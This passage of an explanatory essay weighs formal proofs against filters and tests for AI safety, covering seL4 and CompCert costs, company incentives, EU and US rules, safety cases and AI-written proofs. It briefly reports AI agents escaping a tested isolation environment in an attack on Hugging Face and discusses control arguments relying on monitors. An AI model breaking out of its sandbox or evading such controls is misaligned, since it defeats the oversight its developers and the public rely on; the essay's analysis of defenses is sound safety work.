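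Another common argument is that proofs make a system less capable. For ordinary software, the loss can be small. Passing a message through the verified version of seL4 took 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the fastest unverified version. Programs translated by CompCert ran 12% slower on average than those from a standard compiler at its second level of optimization. The argument is much stronger for neural networks. The image classifiers trained to be provable lost much of their accuracy. By comparison, Anthropic's latest filter probably adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model and refuses about one request in 2,000.

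### Who pays when a rare failure happens?

Competition is the hardest reason to assess. A company that spends an extra year on a proof may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Kaivola and colleagues mention a common complaint in their industry that formal verification "is usually late", and two of the five bugs they missed were in parts they hadn't finished verifying in time. But chip makers compete too, and Intel has kept verifying its chips' arithmetic, so competition doesn't rule out proofs when a company expects a failure to be very expensive.

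An AI company may pay only a small part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose a type of failure happens once in ten years on average and does $10 billion of damage, of which the company pays $100 million. Preventing it is worth $1 billion a year to society but only $10 million a year to the company. If a proof that prevented it cost $50 million a year, the benefit to society would be twenty times the cost, but a company that considered only its own costs would reject it. Such a company would get a much better return from a filter that prevents embarrassing answers every day.

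Filters may still be the right choice for harmful text, because no company can prove a property that nobody knows how to state, whatever its incentives. The two explanations, incentives and the difficulty of specifying harm, lead to different predictions only where engineers can write a specification. If the difficulty of specifying harm were the whole explanation, companies would widely use proofs to isolate their agents, since "no program in this environment contacts an outside server" is a fact about a computer that engineers can specify.

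The attack on Hugging Face suggests that incentives or cost also matter. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment its agents escaped from, but a capable attacker can get around tests. A proof might have ruled out some vulnerabilities the agents used, though not those outside its assumptions. Klein and colleagues' proof, for instance, assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code are correct.

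Cost is a reasonable excuse for at least part of developers' preference for filters. Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4 and its correctness proof at $362 per line of code, and estimate $127 per line for a second kernel. If the software that isolates an agent had 10 million lines, verifying all of it at those rates would cost between $1.3 billion and $3.6 billion. Engineers can avoid most of that cost by making the part they have to trust very small, which is the idea behind seL4. But they would then have to rebuild the systems agents run on, and an agent that needs the internet would still need a connection that someone has to control.

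So it is reasonable for developers to prefer filters on prompts and answers, given what people can specify today. Relying on tests alone to check isolation is harder to defend, especially for agents that a company already suspects could break out.

### What laws and company policies ask for

Rules could change these incentives by requiring proofs, but the main ones are built around testing, risk assessment and documentation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how providers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for evaluations throughout a model's life and continuous checks on whether safeguards work. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says the chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the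 Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

The code doesn't require a formal proof. Developers can choose from its example safeguards, which include filters on inputs and outputs as well as techniques that offer strong quantitative guarantees. But developers who sign the code accept that they may have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If proofs of isolation became normal practice, a regulator could use this clause to argue that tests were no longer enough. The clause changes little for harmful answers, because there is no proof of safety against them that could count as the state of the art.

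California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on them. Neither law requires a mathematical guarantee. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces risks under the Californian and European rules, and draws on international standards for managing AI risk.

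Companies' own policies follow the same pattern. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such policies and describes provisions for evaluating models during training, before release and afterwards. It also notes plans to explore oversight by boards or outside organizations. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but that check doesn't show how likely an untested attack is to succeed.

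OpenAI now supports stricter law. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do. Such requirements could make it more expensive to ignore rare failures, even if they didn't mention proofs. If the law made the company in the earlier example pay $6 billion of the $10 billion in damage, prevention would be worth $600 million a year to it, so it would buy the proof for $50 million.

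### Combining proofs and tests in a safety case

A company can combine different kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, which lays out the evidence and reasoning for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). The idea comes from older safety-critical industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize how AI alignment researchers have used it so far and want to rethink its foundations.

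*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make that an AI system is safe. The first three are that it can't cause a catastrophe, that strong controls would prevent it from causing one, and that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm. The fourth, which people may have to rely on if AI becomes much more powerful, is that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Proofs about permissions fit best in the argument about controls, alongside tests of filters and monitors.

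Suppose a company wants to argue that an agent won't leak customers' files. The argument has three parts: the operating system enforces the agent's permissions, employees set those permissions correctly, and a filter stops private data from appearing in permitted messages. If the chances that these parts fail over a year are at most 0.1%, 1% and 5%, respectively, the chance that at least one fails is at most 6.1%. A perfect proof about the operating system would lower this limit only to 6%. Improving the filter so that its chance of failure is at most 2% would lower the limit to 3.1%.

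The company would therefore be right to work on the filter first. But the filter's 5% must come from tests, and may be far too low if attackers learn from their failures. The proof's contribution would stay the same against such attackers, provided its assumptions hold. A good safety case has to state this difference, because the sum of the three numbers doesn't show it.

Safety cases can cover training as well as release, because an agent can do damage while its developers are still training it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training of its latest models intended for release for two weeks. During the pause, it strengthened and red-teamed its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards on smaller ones. A safety case for resuming training could use these measures as evidence,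 but that evidence consists of tests and monitoring. To include a proof, OpenAI would have to specify what the training environment must prevent and verify the software that enforces those restrictions.

### Do AI-written proofs change the balance?

AI systems are making some of this work easier. For example, two people used a coding agent to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition. Siemens also notes that AI has begun to change formal verification in chip design, along with testing and debugging.

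People can use a proof written by an AI system without trusting the system, as long as they can check the proof. The CompCert compiler already applies this principle when it decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory. The method it uses is hard to prove correct, so Leroy left it unverified, wrote a simple checker for its answers, and proved only the checker correct. If the method makes a mistake, the checker rejects the answer and the compiler stops.

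Having AI write the proofs could remove most of the work from a project like seL4. About 11 of seL4's 20.5 person-years went into proofs specific to the kernel, and another nine into tools and methods that now exist. If AI wrote all the proofs, people would still have to build the kernel and write its specifications, which together took less than three person-years. Updates would also take less work, because an AI system could repair a proof after each change to the code. Companies would have a much weaker excuse for leaving the software that isolates their agents unverified.

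But wrong specifications would remain a problem even with a better proof writer. Kaivola and colleagues' verification missed five bugs, three of them because of incorrect specifications. In one case, the engineers had reused material from an earlier processor in both the circuit and its specification, and had overlooked an intended change. The circuit matched the specification, so a proof could succeed even though both were wrong. Tests of the full chip caught the mistake.

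An AI system can suggest a specification for harm too, but people would have to decide whether it matches what they mean by harm. People could check seL4's specification against a clear idea of what a kernel should do. If they tried to check a specification for harmful advice about chemistry or medicine, they would face the same disagreements and unknown consequences that make harm hard to specify.

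Some proofs may also be too long for any prover, as the complexity results for neural networks suggest. An AI system could help by finding a shorter proof where one exists or by designing a network that is easier to verify. But if every proof for a particular network is too long, even a more intelligent prover can't find a short one.
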